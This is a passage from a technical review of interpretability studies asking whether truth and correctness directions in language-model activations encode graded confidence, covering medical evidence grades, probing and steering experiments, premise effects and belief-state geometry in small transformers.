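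A classifier trained on two of the three grading frameworks (those of Trialstreamer, the CPSTF and the USPSTF) and tested on the third had a median AUROC of 52.0, compared with 53.1 when the grades were shuffled. Transfer between clinical topics was better on average, at 58.0, but ranged from 38.7 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the highest values to topics whose claims came from a single source.

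This failure counts strongly against a general direction for evidence strength in these data. It is weaker evidence that models don't represent evidence strength at all, because the frameworks measure different things and, with Trialstreamer held out, the other two contain only 346 claims in total. Some USPSTF entries are also not complete claims, such as "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy," which names a service without asserting anything about it.

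### Evidence strength and truth

In the full set of graded claims, grade and truth are correlated, and the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 84.2. To separate them, Tayebi Arasteh built a balanced set in which each grade had equal numbers of true and false claims. He had enough claims for only two grades, low (4,000 claims) and high (234). On this set, the grade direction predicted truth at chance (AUROC 50.4), the truth direction had a rank correlation of 0.009 with grade, and the two directions were perpendicular.

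Tayebi Arasteh takes this as a sign that the models represent evidence strength separately from truth, which would fit the separate-axis reading. But the two grades came from different sources. Almost all the low-grade claims were short, standardised sentences from Evidence Inference, a collection of trial results, while the high-grade claims were CPSTF findings and medical reversals. The classifier distinguished the grades with an AUROC of 99.9, probably by detecting differences between the sources. The "grade" direction on this set may therefore encode writing style.

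The nearly perpendicular angle between the grade and truth directions adds little evidence that positions along them are unrelated. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so unrelated directions are normally almost perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also rank activations identically, as the two axes do for activations at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). In the full data, the grade direction predicted truth well even though its cosine with the truth direction was 0.012.

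Tayebi Arasteh fitted the truth direction on pairs from Evidence Inference, such as "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo" and the same sentence with "decreases". A model that hasn't learned the result of that trial may have little reason to prefer either version. In a test on just 34 low-grade claims, a classifier trained to detect truth had a median AUROC of only 58.5. The direction may partly reflect which effects trials usually report, so it may differ from the one that separates "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Germany".

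Some of the truth labels are also doubtful. A medical reversal is supposed to state an old belief that a trial has since shown to be false. But the example that Tayebi Arasteh prints in full correctly reports the trial's finding that lockable pesticide containers did not reduce self-poisoning, and ends by calling this "a reversal". It is still labelled "false". If the other 394 reversals have the same form, most of the high-grade claims are mislabelled and contain a word that identifies their source.

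### Would weak support put a claim in the middle?

The correlation of 0.009 between grade and position on the truth direction might seem to rule out graded confidence. In fact, a graded truth direction could produce exactly this result on a balanced set. Suppose a model is confident about claims with strong evidence and hesitant about those with weak evidence:

| Evidence | True claims | False claims | Average position |
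|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Weak | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Weak evidence moves true claims down and false claims up, so their average position doesn't change. The correlation between grade and position is therefore zero, even though every weakly supported claim lies nearer the middle. Measuring the gap between true and false claims would show the pattern, because the gap shrinks from 4 to 1 as the evidence weakens.

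The study can't measure how the gap between true and false claims changes with evidence grade. True and false claims were almost perfectly separable in the high grade but barely separable in the low grade, as the graded reading predicts. However, all the true high-grade claims in the balanced set were CPSTF findings and nearly all the false ones were reversals, so a classifier could separate them by source or length. Tayebi Arasteh rightly excludes that comparison. It therefore remains open whether weakly supported claims fall in the middle of a truth direction.

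He also tried to change the models' behaviour by adding the grade direction to their activations:

h′ = h + α·m·w

Here w has length 1, m is the average length of an activation at that layer, and α ranges from −1 to 1. Tayebi Arasteh measured how expressed certainty changed with α in six models, and compared this with the effect of random directions. The grade direction had the larger slope in only three of the six, and the average difference was not statistically significant (−0.456, p = 0.39). At the extremes, the added vector was as long as a typical activation, so a weak intervention probably doesn't explain the lack of a specific effect. The result is consistent with the direction mostly reflecting wording. Six models are too few to rule out a modest effect, and he draws no causal conclusion.

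A better experiment would fit the truth direction on well-known medical facts, then test it on true and false claims at every grade of evidence, with matched wording and a single source. If the gap between true and false claims shrank as the evidence weakened, and each claim's position followed the model's credence in it, graded confidence would be a good explanation. If the gap stayed the same while weakly supported claims moved together along another direction, the separate-axis reading would fit better.

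## Answers the model is unsure of

Experimenters write the statements about Paris, Staakess and vitamin A, and the model only reads them. A model can also be unsure of an answer it has to produce itself, such as the year a minor actor was born. To study this, researchers sort questions by whether the model answers them correctly, then look for a direction that separates the two groups' activations. If position along this correctness direction measures confidence, it should rank answers the same way as an independent measure, such as how often the model repeats an answer when asked again.

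### Truth and correctness

"Paris is in Germany" is false, but a model that is nearly certain of this will correctly answer "no" when asked whether Paris is in Germany. The statement should therefore be far out on the false side of a truth direction, while the question should be far out on the correct side of a correctness direction. Suppose the model has a credence of c in a statement, its credences are calibrated, and it always gives the more likely answer. Its chance of answering correctly is then the larger of c and 1 − c:

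| Statement | Credence | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Paris is in Germany | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| An obscure claim the model leans towards | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| An obscure claim the model leans against | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| This fair coin will land heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the credences are spread symmetrically around 0.5, the correlation between the two columns is exactly zero. So a truth direction and a correctness direction could both be perfectly graded and still rank the same items in uncorrelated orders. For yes-or-no questions, the correctness direction would resemble the uncertainty axis of the separate-axis reading.

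Correctness also differs from confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* uses the example of a model that says the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the model gives that answer every time, its confidence is high and its accuracy is zero. Confident errors like this are the most useful test cases because a direction that tracks accuracy would put the question at the low end, while one that tracks confidence would put it at the high end.

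### A direction found before the answer

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for a correctness direction at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and fitted the direction on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. The direction w is the difference of means between questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. Each question's score is its activation h projected onto w, measured from the midpoint m between the two averages:

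score = (h − m)·w / |w|

The researchers then applied the same direction to other kinds of question:

| Questions | Example | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, held out | The collective name of the four Hindu holy books | 0.73–0.83 |
| Cities | The country where Hungerford is located | 0.73–0.88 |
| Notable people | The year Thabo Mbeki was born | 0.68–0.83 |
| Simple sums | 5 plus 2 | 0.78–0.86 |
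| Olympic medals | The country that won a gymnastics event in 1948 | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 0.50–0.60 |

The direction seems to reflect more than the topic or wording of a question. A classifier that used only a separate system's numerical summary of the question's text did worse than the direction on cities and people in all six models, though it did slightly better on trivia in five of them.

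The trivia direction's predictions of success on the word problems were close to chance. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetical correctness along different directions. However, the trivia direction worked well on simple sums, so the difficulty can't be arithmetic in general. It may have more to do with solving a problem in several steps. Directions fitted on the word problems predicted success on them reasonably well, so the activations contain relevant information that the trivia direction doesn't capture. Position along the trivia direction therefore can't serve as a general scale of confidence, even if it works as one for factual questions.

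The experiment by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues leaves open whether position along the direction encodes graded confidence on factual questions, because it recorded one answer per question and marked it right or wrong. The models always chose the most likely next token, so an answer only slightly more likely than the alternatives counted the same as a near-certain one. The researchers also asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage, but they compared the percentages and the projections only with correctness, not with each other.

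The stated confidence percentages may not have been a useful benchmark, since their AUROC on trivia ranged from 0.50 to 0.64. But for Llama 3.3 70B on simple sums, their AUROC was 0.91, higher than the projection's 0.84.

### Where "I don't know" falls

Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to answer. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that these questions lay further towards the negative end of the direction than questions the models answered incorrectly. They suggest that the direction could encode confidence, with models declining to answer only when their confidence is very low.

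This is better evidence for grading than the AUROC figures, because it concerns differences among questions the model failed to answer correctly. The two-cluster reading gives no reason to expect abstentions to be further out than wrong guesses. But the researchers counted "I don't know" as an incorrect answer when they fitted the direction, which could have produced the pattern.

Suppose activations vary along two axes, one for accuracy and one for something found only in abstentions, such as preparation to write a refusal. Correct answers are at (1, 0), wrong guesses at (−1, 0) and abstentions at (−1, −4). If abstentions make up a fifth of the incorrect group, its average is (−1, −0.8), and the direction w is (2, 0.8). The formula above then gives these scores:

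| Response | Position on the accuracy axis | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1.08 |
| Wrong guess | −1 | −0.78 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −2.27 |

Abstentions end up at the extreme even though they are level with wrong guesses on the accuracy axis. An experimenter could rule out the fit as the cause by leaving abstentions out of it and projecting them afterwards.

The other extreme cases could reflect the model's familiarity with a name as easily as its confidence in the answer. When Mistral 7B gave people's birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and its lowest-scoring ones were for the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model put ten years too late. Questions about obscure details of Einstein's life would help separate familiarity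 from confidence, because they combine a famous name with an answer the model is unlikely to know.

### Actual accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* uses a finer-grained measure. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers and calculated the share that were correct. In a separate prompt, they asked the model not to solve the problem but to rate its confidence that it could answer correctly. They then used ridge regression to find one direction that predicts accuracy and another that predicts stated confidence.

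The most detailed results on the nearly orthogonal directions mentioned earlier are for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. The share of variance that a probe explains (R²) reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence, and the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

The activations evidently contain graded information about accuracy. But the researchers fitted this direction directly to graded accuracies, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary correctness direction is graded. Some of the fit may also come from the gap between questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong. The correlation between projection and accuracy was 0.80, and the mean projections for correct and incorrect answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart. If the two groups were equally large, that gap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.69 with a simple right-or-wrong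 label.

Accuracy over repeated samples is also different from confidence. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" 50 times and one that gives 50 different wrong answers both have an accuracy of zero. The share of samples that contain the most common answer would be 1.00 for the first model and 0.02 for the second, and it could be computed from the same 50 samples.

As with the grade and truth directions in medicine, a cosine near zero is weak evidence that two quantities are unrelated, so the researchers compared whole sets of directions. They found ten perpendicular directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence. The average angle between the two sets was 76 to 80 degrees, depending on the layer, which is about the same as for random sets. The stated-confidence probe kept 96 to 99 per cent of its R² after the ten accuracy directions were removed, and the accuracy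 probe kept 72 to 96 per cent after the ten confidence directions were removed. This is good evidence that the two kinds of information are largely separate in this model, although some combinations of positions still had a correlation as high as 0.40.

The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the prompt. The researchers calculated a second pair of directions as differences of means, one between high and low confidence and the other between high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between these two directions rose to 0.26. When it rated its confidence and then solved the problem in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63, which is a strong opposition. A confidence scale found with one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

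Stated confidence changes gradually when researchers push activations along its direction. In Mistral-7B, average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 65 per cent without a push. It fell to 57, 51 and 23 per cent with increasingly strong pushes towards low confidence, and was 65, 89 and 99 per cent with increasingly strong pushes towards high confidence. However, the researchers elicited high and low ratings partly with prompts that told the model how cautious or sure to be. The direction may therefore control how confident the model sounds without changing how it assesses its answer.

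### Confidence in Gemma 3 27B

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in two ways and compared both with correctness. They asked Gemma 3 27B to answer 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. Calibrated confidence was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match the model's accuracy on other questions as closely as possible. For stated confidence, they showed the model its answer in a separate run and had it choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

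They fitted probes to activations at the last token before the answer:

| Predicted quantity | Best result |
|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence | R² of 0.58 |
| Stated confidence | R² of 0.39 |
| Whether the answer is correct | AUROC of 0.59 |

The R² of 0.58 and the AUROC of 0.59 are on different scales, so they are not comparable. If right and wrong answers are equally common and their scores form bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.59 corresponds to an R² of only about 0.03. The activations therefore predicted both kinds of confidence far better than they predicted correctness.

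Calibrated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.62, so even a perfect reading of it would have done little better than the probe. On these questions, a direction that closely followed confidence would have looked like a poor correctness direction, and an experimenter who judged directions only by how well they separate right from wrong answers might discard it.

The 0.58 for calibrated confidence is unsurprising, since the model computes the option probabilities from the same token in its last layer. The 0.39 for stated confidence is more informative because the model gave its rating in a separate run. The two kinds of confidence were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4 across the study's four models. In Gemma, the activations predicted a good deal about each kind that the other did not. Each probe was again fitted to the confidence measure it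 had to predict. The experiment shows that confidence is linearly readable, but it doesn't test whether a direction fitted on right and wrong answers would rank questions by confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared high and low confidence among correct answers alone, which removes correctness as an explanation. They gave the model a fifth option, to abstain, and selected 25 correct answers with high confidence (average calibrated confidence 0.64) and 25 with low confidence (average 0.29). They then added the difference between the groups' average activations to the activations on 500 other questions, at several strengths and in both directions.

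The model abstained 66.5 per cent of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence, and the rate fell almost linearly in between. As the model answered more often, the accuracy of its answers fell slightly, from 59.2 to 53.7 per cent.

This is the clearest sign in these studies that a model can encode and use differences in confidence between equally correct answers. But the researchers selected the two groups by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and of abstaining, so their direction may partly encode a readiness to abstain. Sudden switches on individual questions could also average out to a straight line.

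The token at which the researchers read the activation also matters. In Gemma, activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, barely predicted either kind of confidence. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could predict success at that point, but their questions were open-ended, so the model's confidence didn't depend on options it hadn't read yet.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found that Gemma's activations on trivia questions explain more of its stated confidence once it has answered. Activations just before the answer explained about 20 per cent of the variance, while those at the line break just after it explained 38 per cent in one analysis and about 75 per cent in another. Pushing activations towards high or low confidence at the line break changed the stated rating, but doing so just before the answer had no effect. Gemma therefore seems to form most of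 its confidence assessment after it has answered. A direction fitted at the end of a question could capture how likely the model is to succeed but miss how confident it is in the answer it gives.

### A shift of means

*The Confidence Manifold* uses answers supplied by the experimenter. Its main data are 817 questions, each with correct and incorrect answers, from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. The researchers ran 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters on these question-answer pairs. Because the models read the answers without choosing them, the paper's correctness direction is close to a truth direction for statements.

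Correct and incorrect answers separated best in only two to eight dimensions of the activations. A single dimension gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.93, and the best number of dimensions gave 0.76 to 0.95. Within these dimensions, a rule that compared an activation's distances from the average correct and average incorrect answers did about as well as a trained probe. Rules that also accounted for each group's spread did no better. The researchers conclude that the two groups form similar clouds of points with different means.

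A shift in means is compatible with both the graded and the two-cluster readings. Suppose three correct answers are at positions 1, 2 and 3, and three incorrect ones are at −1, −2 and −3, so the means are +2 and −2. If the model's confidence in the correct answers is 0.6, 0.75 and 0.9, in that order, their position is graded by confidence. Shuffling those confidences would remove the grading but change none of the positions, so the means, spreads and AUROC would stay the same. The paper also reports that each group behaves like one cloud, because splitting it into two or three smaller ones made classification slightly worse. But the spread within a cloud could come from differences in confidence or from differences in topic and phrasing.

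The paper does define a score called "conf", but this is a measure of distance. If dᶜ is the distance from the average correct answer and dⁱ the distance from the average incorrect one, the formula simplifies to

conf = σ(dⁱ − dᶜ)

If the averages are at +2 and −2 on a line, an activation at 0 scores 0.50, one at 1 scores 0.88 and one at 2 scores 0.98. An activation at 3 also scores 0.98, because moving past the average adds equally to both distances. No answer can therefore score as more certain than the average correct one, even if the projection keeps rising with the model's confidence. The researchers define "confidence" as the model's internal representation of correctness, not the uncertainty in its output.

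As with the trivia direction, a position doesn't mean the same thing from one dataset to another. Probes fitted on TruthfulQA alone had average AUROCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other question datasets. Fitting on several datasets together raised the average considerably in the instruction-tuned models, to 0.91 in the best case. A graded scale that held across subjects would therefore need a direction fitted on varied questions.

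Comparing the probes with the models' own judgements gives more direct evidence about confidence. The researchers asked each model whether an answer was correct and recorded the probability of "Yes". On TruthfulQA, this probability had an AUROC of 0.53 in Mistral-7B and 0.64 in Qwen2-7B, while the linear probes reached 0.92 and 0.94. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so identical rankings would have given identical figures. At least for these misconceptions, position along the correctness direction doesn't follow the confidence the models express when asked. On three collections of more ordinary questions, the two methods had similar AUROCs in Qwen2-7B, but they could still have ranked the answers differently within the correct and incorrect groups.

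## Evidence supplied by the experimenter

An experimenter who supplies the evidence knows how far a model's credence should move. Suppose a hidden lamp is equally likely to be red or blue, and a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time reports red. The credence that the lamp is red should rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If a second, independent sensor of the same accuracy also reports red, the credence should rise to 0.94, and if it reports blue, the credence should return to 0.5. An experimenter cannot calculate this for an obscure fact, such as the birth year of a minor actor, because nobody knows how strong the evidence in the training data was.

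To measure how evidence changes a statement's position along a truth direction, experiments have placed sentences that support or contradict the statement before it. These experiments can test whether the position moves the right way. Experiments with artificial data control the exact strength of the evidence, but they have not used truth directions.

### A premise and a hypothesis

Schouten and colleagues placed a premise before a hypothesis and scored the hypothesis with several kinds of truth probe. Some pairs describe a picture that the model isn't given, such as the premise "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". Other pairs come from school science. In one example, the premises are "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" and "December is during the winter for New York", and the hypothesis is an answer to the question of when New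 York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises entail the answer "December" and contradict "June".

Each premise ends with the words "is correct" or "is incorrect". Schouten and colleagues also removed the premises, replaced them with unrelated ones, or swapped their letters for random characters. An entailed hypothesis should then score as follows, and a contradicted one should show the reverse:

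| Premise | Expected score of an entailed hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Affirmed | Higher than with no premise |
| Random letters, or unrelated | The same as with no premise |
| Denied, and the model accepts the denial | No higher than with no premise |
| Denied, but the model trusts its own view of the premise | The same as when affirmed |

In the last two rows, a model could sensibly follow either of two policies. If it has learned where New York is, it could reasonably ignore a text that contradicts what it learned.

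These are the average scores from difference-of-means probes on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Schouten and colleagues fitted some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises.

| Premise before an entailed hypothesis | Science, fitted without premises | Science, fitted with premises | Pictures, fitted without premises | Pictures, fitted with premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
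| Affirmed | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Denied | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Absent (all hypotheses) | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Affirmed premises moved the scores the right way, even for probes fitted without premises. A direction found on isolated statements therefore responds to evidence in the text. On the science questions, Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was both insensitive to the premise and more accurate than chance. On the pictures, however, a variant of CCS fitted without premises was insensitive to the captions but still reached an accuracy of 0.63, because the wording of a hypothesis in that dataset partly reveals whether it is true.

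Oddly, denying true science facts removed most of the premise's effect, even though the model had good reason to disregard those denials. Denying a picture's caption made little or no difference, although the model had no independent knowledge of the picture. This may be partly because a wrong caption can be nearly right. If "Four children are playing in some water" is incorrect because there are five children, there are still children playing in water. The position may also partly follow a shared topic, since a denied caption mentions children and water just as an affirmed one does.

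The model's own answers had the same flaw. Its relative probability of "correct" over "incorrect" for an entailed hypothesis about a picture averaged 0.57 after an affirmed caption and 0.58 after a denied one. The probe might therefore be accurately measuring the credence of a model that handles denials badly. Comparing the probe's output with the correct credence can't distinguish a poor probe from a model that reasons poorly, so the experimenter also needs the model's answers.

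Irrelevant text also moved the scores. Schouten and colleagues express each error as a multiple of the premise effect, which is the change in score that the affirmed premise produces:

error = |score after irrelevant text − score with no premise| / |premise effect|

If a relevant premise raises a score from 0.5 to 0.7 and an unrelated one raises it to 0.6, the error is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. For the difference-of-means probes fitted without premises, random letters had an average error of 0.68 on science and 0.99 on pictures, and unrelated premises had errors of 0.79 and 1.10. On pictures, an irrelevant sentence typically moved the hypothesis about as far as a relevant one. These averages may exaggerate the problem, because the ratio becomes very large when a relevant premise has almost no effect, although the published figures are trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme values. Errors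 were smaller, at 0.51 to 0.73, when the fitting data included premises.

The order of the scores is more informative than their size. Schouten and colleagues rescaled the probes so that their scores without premises had equal variance. This makes the probes comparable, but a score of 0.71 does not necessarily mean a credence of 0.71. The scores are also averages, so they could have risen because more hypotheses moved into the true group.

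### Moving the premise

If position along the direction encodes credence, lowering the model's credence in a premise should change its credence in what follows from it. Schouten and colleagues tested this in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They shifted the model's representations of affirmed science premises towards the false side of the direction, at the word "correct" and the full stop after it, and then scored the hypothesis along the same direction. As expected, entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points.

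Probability theory gives the size of change to expect. For a premise Q and a hypothesis H,

P(H) = P(Q) × P(H given Q) + (1 − P(Q)) × P(H given not-Q)

Suppose H has a probability of 0.9 if the premise is true and 0.5 if it is false. Lowering the credence in the premise from 1 to 0.75 lowers P(H) from 0.9 to 0.8, and lowering it to 0 lowers P(H) to 0.5. The push was as long as the distance between the average true and false statements, so one might expect the full drop to 0.5. The effect may have been smaller because the model could still use the premise's other words, whose activations were not changed. Schouten and colleagues accordingly describe the direction as one of the causes of the inference.

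As with Marks and Tegmark's intervention, the average doesn't show whether confidence fell a little in every premise or sharply in a few. This experiment improves on theirs by making every push the same length, so a shorter push can't explain why the direction from logistic regression again had the smallest effect. However, each direction was also used to measure its own effect, so the results are still not fully comparable.

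### Longer differences and turned differences

Context can change the truth direction itself. *How Context Shapes Truth* measured this separately for each statement. The researchers gave four models a statement and told them to write a text that supported or refuted it, with or without a relevant passage such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. They took the activation just before the model began to write, and subtracted the one for the false text from the one for the true text:

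v = h(true text) − h(false text)

They then compared v with and without context, measuring the angle between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers. The angle narrowed in the middle layers, then stayed about the same or widened again. Context usually lengthened v in the middle layers. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average ratio ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 across eight datasets. The formula squares both lengths, so 1.34 would mean that v became about 16 per cent longer.

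A longer v means that the true and false versions are further apart, but does not necessarily mean that the model is more confident. A frozen probe measures only the part of v that lies along the probe's own direction. If context makes v 16 per cent longer and also turns it by 60 degrees, the gap along the original direction becomes 1.16 × cos 60°, or 0.58 times what it was, so the probe would show weaker separation even though v is longer. A longer v could also result from an overall increase in the norm of the activations.

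On a single graded axis, evidence could only lengthen, shorten or reverse v, so it would always turn v by 0 or 180 degrees. Evidence that lowered a credence from 0.9 to 0.1, for example, would reverse v without changing its length. The intermediate angles in this study therefore show that context changes something besides position on one axis. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned v further than passages that agreed with it, and in Llama the contradicting passages turned v 13 to 22 degrees further than random passages did. Yet contradicting and agreeing passages both lengthened v in Llama's last layer, by factors of 1.20 and 1.34 respectively.

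These changes are hard to interpret as changes in belief, because the models had instructions about which side to take. For a true statement, v is the difference between preparing to support it and preparing to refute it, and a model can do either whatever it believes. The angle and length also had no consistent relationship with changes in the models' output probabilities.

### The beliefs of an ideal observer

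To test whether a network encodes the right amount of confidence, an experimenter needs evidence whose strength is known exactly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between states and emits a token at each step. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

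One of their examples is a process that repeats three digits: a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random digit. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is. After each digit, the observer multiplies the probability of each state by the chance that the state would have produced that digit, moves each result to the next state in the cycle, and divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

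| Digits read | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The belief in each row is exact. Two beliefs can differ even when they give the same prediction for the next digit. For example, the observer gives the next digit an even chance of being 0 both before reading anything and after reading "1, 0", but its predictions for later digits differ between the two cases.

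For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process with three states and three tokens. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty, and the possible beliefs form a fractal pattern within it. They trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token and then looked for a linear map from its 64-component activations a to the observer's beliefs b:

b ≈ Wa + c

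Here W is a matrix of weights and c is a constant vector. The map reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. It remained accurate when Shai and colleagues fitted it on a fifth of the activations and tested it on the rest. When they paired the activations with beliefs at random, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the flexibility of the regression doesn't explain the fractal.

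Shai and colleagues used a second process to test whether the network encoded only its prediction of the next token. An observer of this process can hold 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same prediction. The distances between the beliefs recovered from the activations closely matched the distances between the observer's beliefs (R² of 0.95), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). Here no single layer contained the whole pattern, and they recovered it only by joining the activations from all layers. A truth direction fitted at one layer could miss information about credence in the same way.

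Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Linear encoding therefore wasn't inevitable, and training seems to tend to produce it. Shai and colleagues did not change the encoded beliefs to test whether the network uses them, and their processes had only three to five states.

### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

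Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, repeated the test on text closer to English. He had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while he pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the active direction had a 95 per cent chance of staying the same, and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. The documents look like ordinary web text, but each token carries a little evidence about which direction was active.

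Jerpelea then trained a smaller model, with 110 million parameters, on these documents alone. He also calculated the beliefs of an ideal observer with full knowledge of the ring and of how Gemma writes under each push. A linear map from the small model's activations explained 49 per cent of the variance in these beliefs. The map's most probable state was correct 57.7 per cent of the time, against 76.2 per cent for the observer and 12.5 per cent for guessing. A model trained on text without any pushes recovered the beliefs far less accurately.

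The lower fit is unsurprising, because each token adds only about 0.05 to 0.1 natural log units of evidence. A single report from the lamp sensor provides log 4, or 1.39, which is as much as roughly 14 to 28 tokens. The small model also had to learn how Gemma writes, while the observer was given that information.

The R² of 0.49 is also weaker evidence of graded encoding than Shai and colleagues' result because, as Jerpelea points out, the observer becomes nearly certain after enough tokens in one state, so a map that only identified the active state would explain some of the variance. A second comparison model, trained on documents in which the active direction jumped to any of the other seven instead of to a neighbour, could not have learned the ring but still reached an R² of 0.41 on the original documents. Testing only the tokens at which the observer's highest probability lay between,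 say, 0.4 and 0.7 would show how well the activations encode intermediate beliefs.

In these experiments, the experimenter planted the hidden variable. *Stories in Space* (2026) instead fitted linear probes to graded beliefs about concepts such as happiness and sadness as a story unfolds. The probes were miscalibrated at first, and steering towards sadness also changed the belief in anger. Steering along one direction can evidently change several beliefs, which would complicate raising a model's credence in one statement without affecting its credence in others.

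Networks can therefore encode graded probabilities linearly, and Shai and colleagues' small transformers did so very accurately. This does not establish that a truth direction is graded, because the directions were found differently. Shai and colleagues and Jerpelea fitted their maps to the graded beliefs themselves and could use any part of the activation. A truth direction is fitted to statements that are clearly true or clearly false, and the fitting does not require uncertain statements to fall in between. An experimenter could easily study this with the artificial processes by fitting a direction using only sequences that leave the observer nearly certain of one state or another, then checking where the uncertain sequences fall. The two cases also differ in how useful the probabilities are to the model. In these experiments they help to predict nearly every token, whereas a model may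 rarely need a precise credence in a statement about Denver.

### Even steps or shrinking steps

A graded direction could be proportional to credence or to the log-odds of credence. A sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time is four times as likely to report red when the lamp is red as when it is blue. Each report of red therefore multiplies the odds by 4, and adds log 4, or 1.39, to the log-odds. The last two columns give the position of "The lamp is red" on each scale, with the first report counted as one step:

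| Reports of red | Credence | Log-odds | Position if proportional to credence | Position if proportional to log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 2.77 | 1.47 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.985 | 4.16 | 1.62 | 3 |

If position encodes log-odds, every report moves the statement equally far. If it encodes credence, the second report moves the statement less than half as far as the first, and no amount of evidence can move it more than 1.67 times the first step in total. The test can distinguish the two only if the evidence becomes strong. If the credence started at 0.2, for example, two reports would raise it to 0.5 and then 0.8, which are equal steps on both scales.

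Shai and colleagues' map recovered probabilities so closely that they must be linearly readable in that network. Log-odds could also be linearly readable there, because an activation has many directions. A transformer's last step computes the logarithms of the next-token probabilities (up to a constant) as weighted sums of the final, normalised activation. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives a mathematical construction that uses both forms. The activation first contains a sum of vectors, one for each possible task, weighted by the probability of that task. A later layer approximates the logarithm needed for the output. If models work this way, the right scale for a truth direction could depend on the layer.

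*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) studies a task much like the lamp example. Each short sequence has a hidden cause and two clues, and each clue agrees with the cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set of symbols. At 0.8, an ideal observer has log-odds of 1.39 after one clue, then 2.77 if the second clue agrees with the first or 0 if it conflicts. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with about 4,000 parameters each, and withheld some combinations of clues to test whether the networks could apply what they had learned to new symbols. The networks did so imperfectly, but far better than a random baseline.

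The network's mechanism matters for truth directions. After the attention step, one coordinate of the activation carries the direction of the evidence, in a representation Mohammadpour and Franke describe as categorical. The final layer normalisation accounts for the number of symbols read and turns this categorical signal into an approximate probability. As an illustration, suppose the coordinate is 1 after one clue and still 1 after two agreeing clues, while the length of the whole activation falls from 2 to 1. Dividing the coordinate by the length gives 0.5 and then 1, so the second clue doubles the normalised signal even though the coordinate didn't change.

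A probe on that coordinate before normalisation would find two clusters, even though the network's predictions are graded. Two clusters along a truth direction would therefore not prove that a model lacks graded confidence. In Shai and colleagues' network, by contrast, the map worked almost equally well before and after the final normalisation (errors of 0.0004 and 0.0003), so small transformers can apparently solve such problems in different ways.

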